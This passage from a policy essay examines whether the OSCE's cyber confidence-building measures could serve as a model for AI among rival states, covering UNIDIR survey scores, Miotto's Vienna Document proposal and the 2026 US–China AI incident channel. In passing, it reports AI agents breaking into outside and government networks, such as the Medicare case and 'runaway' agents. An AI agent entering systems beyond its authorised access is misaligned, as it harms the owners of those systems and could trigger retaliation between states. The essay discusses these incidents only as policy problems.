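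- **Joint red teaming and table-top exercises** (CBM 12, and the exercises states already hold on CBM 3). The OSCE list has nothing like red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.
- **Dataset and evaluation sharing** (CBM 5, on exchanging good practice). Developers would pool examples of requests that models ought to refuse, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. Export rules restrict some of the relevant science.

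These measures differ most from the OSCE's list in who would carry them out. Shoker and colleagues say that either AI companies or governments could do so, since most developers of foundation models are not states. A company can share information about incidents or publish a system card without consensus among 57 governments.

Shoker and colleagues do not use the OSCE cyber measures as a model. They took their categories from a UN list of military CBMs. They left cyber risks out of scope, saying the topic deserved its own forum and citing work at NATO and the UN. That division was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend after 2026, when foundation models themselves broke into outside systems.

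The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) approached the subject from governments' perspective. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) sorts existing CBMs on cyber, outer space, biological weapons and conventional forces into actions to take (transparency and cooperation) and actions to avoid (constraint). It draws on the OSCE's 2016 text for examples of sharing information, naming contacts, consultation and capacity-building. Its only example of constraint is the 1999 Vienna Document, which limited how often states could hold very large military exercises.

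Puscas draws on the OSCE measures and credits the organisation with an important role in cyber CBMs, but does not recommend copying them. In the typology, Puscas does not judge whether the measures succeeded, and warns that existing CBMs may be of limited use as templates because AI is complex and used in so many fields. Experience in other fields also gives reason for caution. States file their yearly Biological Weapons Convention forms inconsistently, and an honest mistake in a form can create suspicion. In outer space, talks between governments stalled, and companies worked out good practice among themselves to protect their investments.

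At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR discussed ten possible measures with delegates from a selection of UN member states in every regional group. Some said that regional CBMs had worked well in cyber. Others feared that small groups would settle on local standards that nobody could later merge. Some worried that AI has no agreed definition, but participants replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon.

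The delegates also scored each measure from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. Puscas gives average scores but not the number of respondents, and presents the results as illustrative. Where a measure had two options for carrying it out, the table gives both scores in order. The last column, which was not part of the survey, matches the measures to OSCE measures on the same subject.

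| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact | Nearest OSCE measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies: commit to writing one; share good practice | 3.7; 3.6 | 3.3; 3.2 | CBM 7 |
| Common terms and standards for AI safety: expert exchanges; a new international mechanism | 3.1; 2.8 | 3.3; 3.1 | CBM 9 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons: publish methods; fund training | 3.0; 3.3 | 3.3; 3.4 | None for reviews; CBM 5 for training |
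| Talks between armed forces: scenarios that could escalate; uses other than weapons | 3.4; 3.3 | 3.5; 3.4 | CBM 11, but among cyber experts |
| Civilian safety research: fund it at home; unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.3; 3.5 | 2.8; 3.2 | CBM 12 |
| Agreed principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | None |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | None |
| Good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 | CBM 5 |
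| Preventing proliferation and misuse: domestic controls; international expert meetings | 3.3; 3.5 | 3.3; 3.4 | CBM 6; CBM 12 |
| A UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 | The Informal Working Group |

Many of the gaps between scores are only a tenth or two, which means little when the number of voters is unknown, so the two ends of the scale are more informative. Delegates found national strategies easiest to accept, and the OSCE has had such a measure since 2013. They expected agreed principles or limits for high-risk uses to have the most impact, but the OSCE's cyber list has no counterpart to these. Puscas suggests that they scored lower on acceptability because they imply a politically binding document.

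A new expert group was the least popular idea, although the OSCE's own process began with one in 2012. Puscas attributes the low score partly to fear of duplicating other talks and partly to the strain on small delegations. Some respondents, however, scored new international bodies highly. If states want measures but no new group to draft them, an existing body will have to draft them.

### From new measures to old instruments

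In 2025, Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, asked what states could borrow for AI from the Vienna Document, under which they exchange information about their armed forces and allow inspections. Most earlier writers had invented measures for AI. Miotto does not expect states to amend the document while Russia's war against Ukraine continues, and proposes that states inside and outside the OSCE draw on it for separate, voluntary measures.

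The argument depends on a distinction between software and hardware. Miotto thinks system cards and software inspections have little chance because states will not show rivals the weaknesses of their military AI. Even a willing state might have nothing conclusive to show, because experts are unsure how to test whether such systems behave as intended. The machines that carry the software are easier to discuss. If a state sends a drone with AI navigation to patrol its border, the neighbours may care more about why the drone is there than how well its software works. The Vienna Document already has provisions on military budgets, doctrine, and research and development, and states could use similar ones to explain such deployments.

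Of the three works, only Miotto's presents the OSCE cyber measures as a model, which it calls "existing" and "successful". Miotto uses them to support the narrower claim that states which distrust each other will still exchange information on doctrine and organisation, though they are unlikely to let rivals watch their cyber exercises. Miotto considers the measures successful because the OSCE adopted sixteen of them with a wide scope. The later implementation record supports the claim that states will exchange strategies, but it doesn't show that these exchanges changed any state's behaviour in a crisis.

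Miotto's approach suits tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft, which the Vienna Document covers. It leaves out warships and nuclear command systems, and it would help little in the Medicare case. A company's AI agent runs in a data centre, so there is no vehicle at the border to count or military budget line to declare.

In 2026 the discussion inside the OSCE stayed more general. After Geneva, the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship recommended that states build "a coherent OSCE approach on emerging technologies" and that OSCE bodies do more for confidence-building in this area. The recommendations name no specific measure and do not mention the sixteen cyber measures. In September the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, told the OSCE's Economic and Environmental Forum that the organisation must make anticipating new technologies a firm part of its work, according to the OSCE.

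A rule on warning other states about a runaway AI agent would fill the clearest gap in the existing measures, and earlier proposals contain parts of such a rule. Shoker and colleagues cite Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's suggestion of an international agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems, mainly in the air and at sea. A participant at UNIDIR's workshop suggested a mechanism for signalling unexpected behaviour by an AI system. The nearest working precedent in Puscas's typology is for space objects. A UN expert group recommended that states notify others when an object is about to make a dangerous, uncontrolled return to Earth. A company may be the first to know about a runaway AI agent, so the rule would also have to specify whom the company should tell and how quickly.

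## Whether the cyber measures are a sound model for rival states on AI

The case for using the OSCE's cyber measures as a model for AI rests on five premises:

1. Rival states can agree on measures without agreeing on definitions.
2. Measures lower the risk of conflict even if nobody can verify them.
3. The governments and companies that matter take part.
4. A body that decides by consensus can keep up with the technology.
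5. The danger comes from misunderstanding, which CBMs exist to clear up.

If all five premises hold, rivals could adopt most of the sixteen measures, replace "ICT" with "AI" in the text, and expect some benefit. But each premise can fail independently of the others. Even a good set of measures does little if the main AI powers don't join, or against a government that intends to do harm.

### Agreement without shared definitions

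The OSCE states gave up on their common glossary and cooperated on cyber incidents anyway, but AI is harder to define than ICT, which refers to computers and the networks between them. "AI" covers chatbots, drone navigation and programs that rank targets for a commander, and a measure that suits one of these may make no sense for another.

Outer space is the best precedent for adopting CBMs without agreed definitions. A UN group of government experts produced a consensus report on space CBMs in 2013, although states had not defined a space weapon. Puscas lists among its recommendations notice of planned launches, of manoeuvres that could endanger other spacecraft and of intentional break-ups in orbit. To define a space weapon, states would have had to settle whether a satellite that can grip another one for repairs counts as a weapon. The notices avoid that argument because they depend on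 physical events, such as a launch, and not on what the satellite is for.

There are fewer events of this kind in AI. A break-in by an AI agent counts once someone has found it, but "a serious AI incident" could mean almost anything. So states need to agree on which events should trigger a call, though they can do without a definition of AI.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, even though their announcements used different names for the technology. The American announcement referred to "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, while the Chinese one referred to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi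 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement didn't use it.

What would trigger an alert on the US–China channel remains unclear. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 2013 space report contains a useful test for such gaps. For any measure, states should be able to say who carries it out, what exactly they do, and why, when and how they do it, and then answer the same questions about confirming that it happened. CBM 8 does fairly well on this test because each state names a contact and reports changes within thirty days, and the OSCE Secretariat checks whether the contact replies. The public knows little about the US–China channel beyond its purpose.

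### Measures that nobody can verify

Cyber tools are easy to copy and hard to inspect. Even an accurate count of them would reveal little, because a tool that exploits a software flaw may be highly effective one day and useless the next, after the target installs an update. Even when a victim finds the malware, its owner remains uncertain. Pleil describes attackers who plant foreign-language markers in their code to implicate someone else, and others who take over attack infrastructure that a third party built.

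AI is easier to inspect at the training stage, because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres whose power supply and cooling are hard to hide. Inspectors could count those chips roughly as they count tanks. But a count would show only how much computing power a state has, not how it is used, since the same chips can train a model for military planning or answer customers' questions. A state may also use chips in another country, which inspectors would miss if they counted only those on its own soil. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

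After training, the advantage mostly disappears. The finished model is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and people can copy that file much as they copy malware. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. A government might therefore learn from inspections how large a model its rival could train, but not what the rival trained, who holds copies or what instructions the copies run under. Those last facts matter most when a government finds an AI agent in its network.

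States would have to rely on what others tell them, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that this can work badly. The treaty has no inspection system. Its members have instead agreed to file forms on their laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Puscas calls the submissions "rather scant and inconsistent". Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the bigger and more persistent problem.

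A form that arrives on time can also raise suspicion if it is inaccurate. A state may declare no major changes although its biotechnology industry has advanced greatly, or two of its agencies may fail to coordinate their answers. A rival that compares the form with public information will notice the mismatch but won't know whether the state was careless or hiding something, which is the doubt the forms were supposed to remove. A yearly form on AI capabilities would probably fare worse, because the technology changes within months and companies hold most of the facts.

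This objection has a good answer, but only for some measures. The 2013 space report distinguishes CBMs about capabilities from CBMs about behaviour. The biological forms mostly cover capabilities, so their value depends on trusting the state that fills them in. An incident warning concerns behaviour, and the state that receives it can check much of it. If Country B tells Country A that a company's AI agent entered a particular server on Tuesday night, Country A can look at the server's records.

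A cannot check whether B has withheld something else. But if A later finds an intrusion that B knew about, A will believe less of what B says next time. Puscas reports that governments have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped a long-standing voluntary practice, such as self-reporting on nuclear activities. A new AI channel has no such history, so a government would lose less by staying silent in the channel's early years.

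The OSCE's cyber measures are therefore a sound model for rival states on AI where they provide for contact points, warnings and consultations, but a weak one where they call for declarations of what a state has. Rivals would do better to start from CBM 3, on consultations, and CBM 8, on contact points, than from CBM 7, on national strategies, even though UNIDIR's delegates found strategies easiest to accept.

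### China, the companies and the UN directory

China is not an OSCE participating State, so AI measures adopted there would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. But China has worked on cyber CBMs elsewhere. Pleil surveys six organisations with such measures, including the ASEAN Regional Forum, which adopted a cyber work plan in 2015, and the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia, which has had its own since 2021. China belongs to both, and the United States and Russia also take part in the ASEAN Regional Forum.

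The United Nations followed in 2023 with a global set of measures, and Pleil finds that states implementing it have built on their longer regional experience. The global directory of contacts is the clearest example. In 2021 a UN working group open to all member states recommended that governments consider naming contacts at the technical, policy and diplomatic levels. By 2023 the group recommended regular meetings of the contacts and tabletop exercises, much like the OSCE's. The UN wording makes allowances for states with less capacity.

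Regional practice could plausibly spread worldwide this way, with a smaller group working out a procedure and the UN then offering a looser version to all states, including China. But the process is slow. The UN's 2023 report came ten years after CBM 8. The directory is also designed for cyber incidents. A cyber official is the right person to call about an AI agent in a government network, but perhaps not about a military AI system that has misread a radar signal. States could list a second contact for such cases in the same directory.

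The United States and China moved more quickly in 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

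Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

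A contact channel and an exchange of good practice closely resemble CBM 8 and CBM 5, respectively. The talks therefore suggest that rivals find this kind of measure acceptable for AI and can agree on it without the OSCE.

Talks between two governments are easy to break off, however. The United States suspended its bilateral cyber working group with Russia in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. But the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still reached an understanding on AI. Keeping chips out of the AI talks may protect them, as avoiding attribution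 has protected the OSCE's working group.

Two-way talks also leave out other states. A US–China channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. The UN directory at least lets any two member states find each other's contacts.

The absence of companies is harder to fix, because neither the directory nor the OSCE list includes them. A government could use CBM 14, on partnerships with business, to bring AI developers into its crisis exercises and settle in advance who answers when a foreign government calls. Under CBM 16, on reporting software vulnerabilities, a company whose AI agent entered a system through an unknown flaw could report the flaw and disclose the intrusion when explaining how it learned of the flaw. Both measures depend on the company's goodwill unless national law requires more.

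Companies may also see little point in taking part. Puscas notes that many of the technicians who handle cyber incidents regard the diplomats' CBMs as a rebranding of standards they already use. But technical standards don't provide a government's backing. When state A suspects state B's intelligence service, a company's statement that its product malfunctioned will be more credible if B's government is willing to vouch for it.

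### Whether a consensus body can keep up

The OSCE adopted its first eleven measures nineteen months after creating its working group, and it has added none since March 2016. Since then, AI has gone from a minor subject in cyber diplomacy to a source of real intrusions. Any of the 57 governments can block a new measure, whereas Washington and Beijing needed only each other's consent.

Defenders of the model can answer that the old measures don't need replacing because their wording is broad enough to cover new cases, such as break-ins by AI agents. Narrower texts have been harder to adapt. According to Puscas, critics have repeatedly warned that scientific change could make the forms under the Biological Weapons Convention outdated. The eleven guiding principles that a UN expert group adopted in 2019 apply only to lethal autonomous weapons, so they don't cover a company's AI agent in a foreign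 network.

The drawback of broad wording is that governments may disagree about whether it covers a new case. Suppose state A asks state B for consultations about a flood of AI-generated videos before an election. State B could reply that the videos concern free speech or domestic politics, not ICT security, and nothing in CBM 3 would settle the disagreement.

The OSCE has kept its system current mostly by adding procedures and guidance under its sixteen existing measures, such as the consultation procedure and the handbook on severity scales. Willing governments could prepare guidance on AI incidents in the same way, perhaps in months. But they could not use this method to create new commitments, such as sharing the results of safety tests or keeping AI out of certain weapons.

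Moving quickly has drawbacks too. The US and China agreed on their channel within a week of its being proposed, but almost two months later it was still not publicly clear who would staff it. The OSCE's contact list took years to fill, but the Secretariat tests it twice a year. Rivals copying the model could sensibly fix a few broad commitments by consensus and leave the forms, thresholds and exercises to a technical group that can revise them without going back to ministers.

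### Accidents, intended harm and the race

Confidence-building measures suit accidents like the AI incidents of 2026, which a victim could have mistaken for espionage. Pleil describes an older version of the problem, malware that spreads by itself far beyond its intended target. In both cases, a prompt, truthful explanation removes a reason to retaliate.

But governments also fear what their rivals do on purpose. Ten days after speaking of misunderstanding, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. If a state has ordered an attack, a consultation can convey a warning or a threat, but there is no error to correct.

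A race to build stronger AI need not involve any misunderstanding either. Each government may correctly believe that the other is trying to get ahead, and speed up for that reason. More openness could make matters worse, because a government that learns its rival is closer than it thought has a reason to hurry. Trump evidently saw no conflict between a CBM and a race. In September he agreed to the alert channel and, according to The Straits Times, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

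The reply is that a race makes accidents more likely and rivals quicker to suspect each other, so a communication channel is worth having even if it slows nobody down. That seems right, but it supports CBMs only as a precaution during the race and gives no reason to expect that they will end it. Exchanges on testing might ease the race a little if each side came to believe that the other was not skipping tests to save time, but this would again be hard to verify.

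The Shenzhen summit produced one understanding aimed at restraint. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he described the rule as covering "any military decisions" in one sentence and only a "major military operation" in another. The narrower wording would likely exclude a drone that selects a single target. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved what the machine proposed. The OSCE's cyber measures offer no guidance on this, and the Vienna Document's limits apply to large exercises, which other states can see.

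### Before binding rules or instead of them

Even if CBMs do not restrain states, they may still help bring about rules that do. Governments have argued over this in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Puscas finds support for CBMs among states that otherwise want very different results from those talks.

Some states want a treaty and see CBMs as an addition to it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping mainly of developing countries, stressed in a working paper that CBMs should not replace a legally binding instrument. A group of states that proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol made the same point. Pakistan argued in 2023 that such measures get their meaning from binding rules, which they complement but do not replace. These states worry that a government that dislikes a treaty can point to its voluntary measures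 and say it has already acted.

Puscas places Russia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom in the other camp, which treats CBMs as a goal in themselves. None of the three quite says that CBMs should replace a treaty. Russia's 2022 paper discusses them as part of regional and global collective security, without linking them to new law. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and give CBMs priority. The United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not substitute for CBMs, but added that CBMs do not rule out a later treaty and would still be needed to implement one.

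The British point is hard to dispute, since a ban on certain weapons would not establish whom to call when one malfunctions, but it doesn't address the first camp's worry about delay. Puscas observes that states' support for CBMs matched the positions they already held on a treaty. A government's support for CBMs is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept binding limits later.

European experience partly supports the hopeful view. The voluntary measures of 1975 led within eleven years to compulsory inspections under the Stockholm Document, though these were still not legally binding. The OSCE adopted its first cyber measures thirteen years ago, but they have not yet led to inspections or limits.
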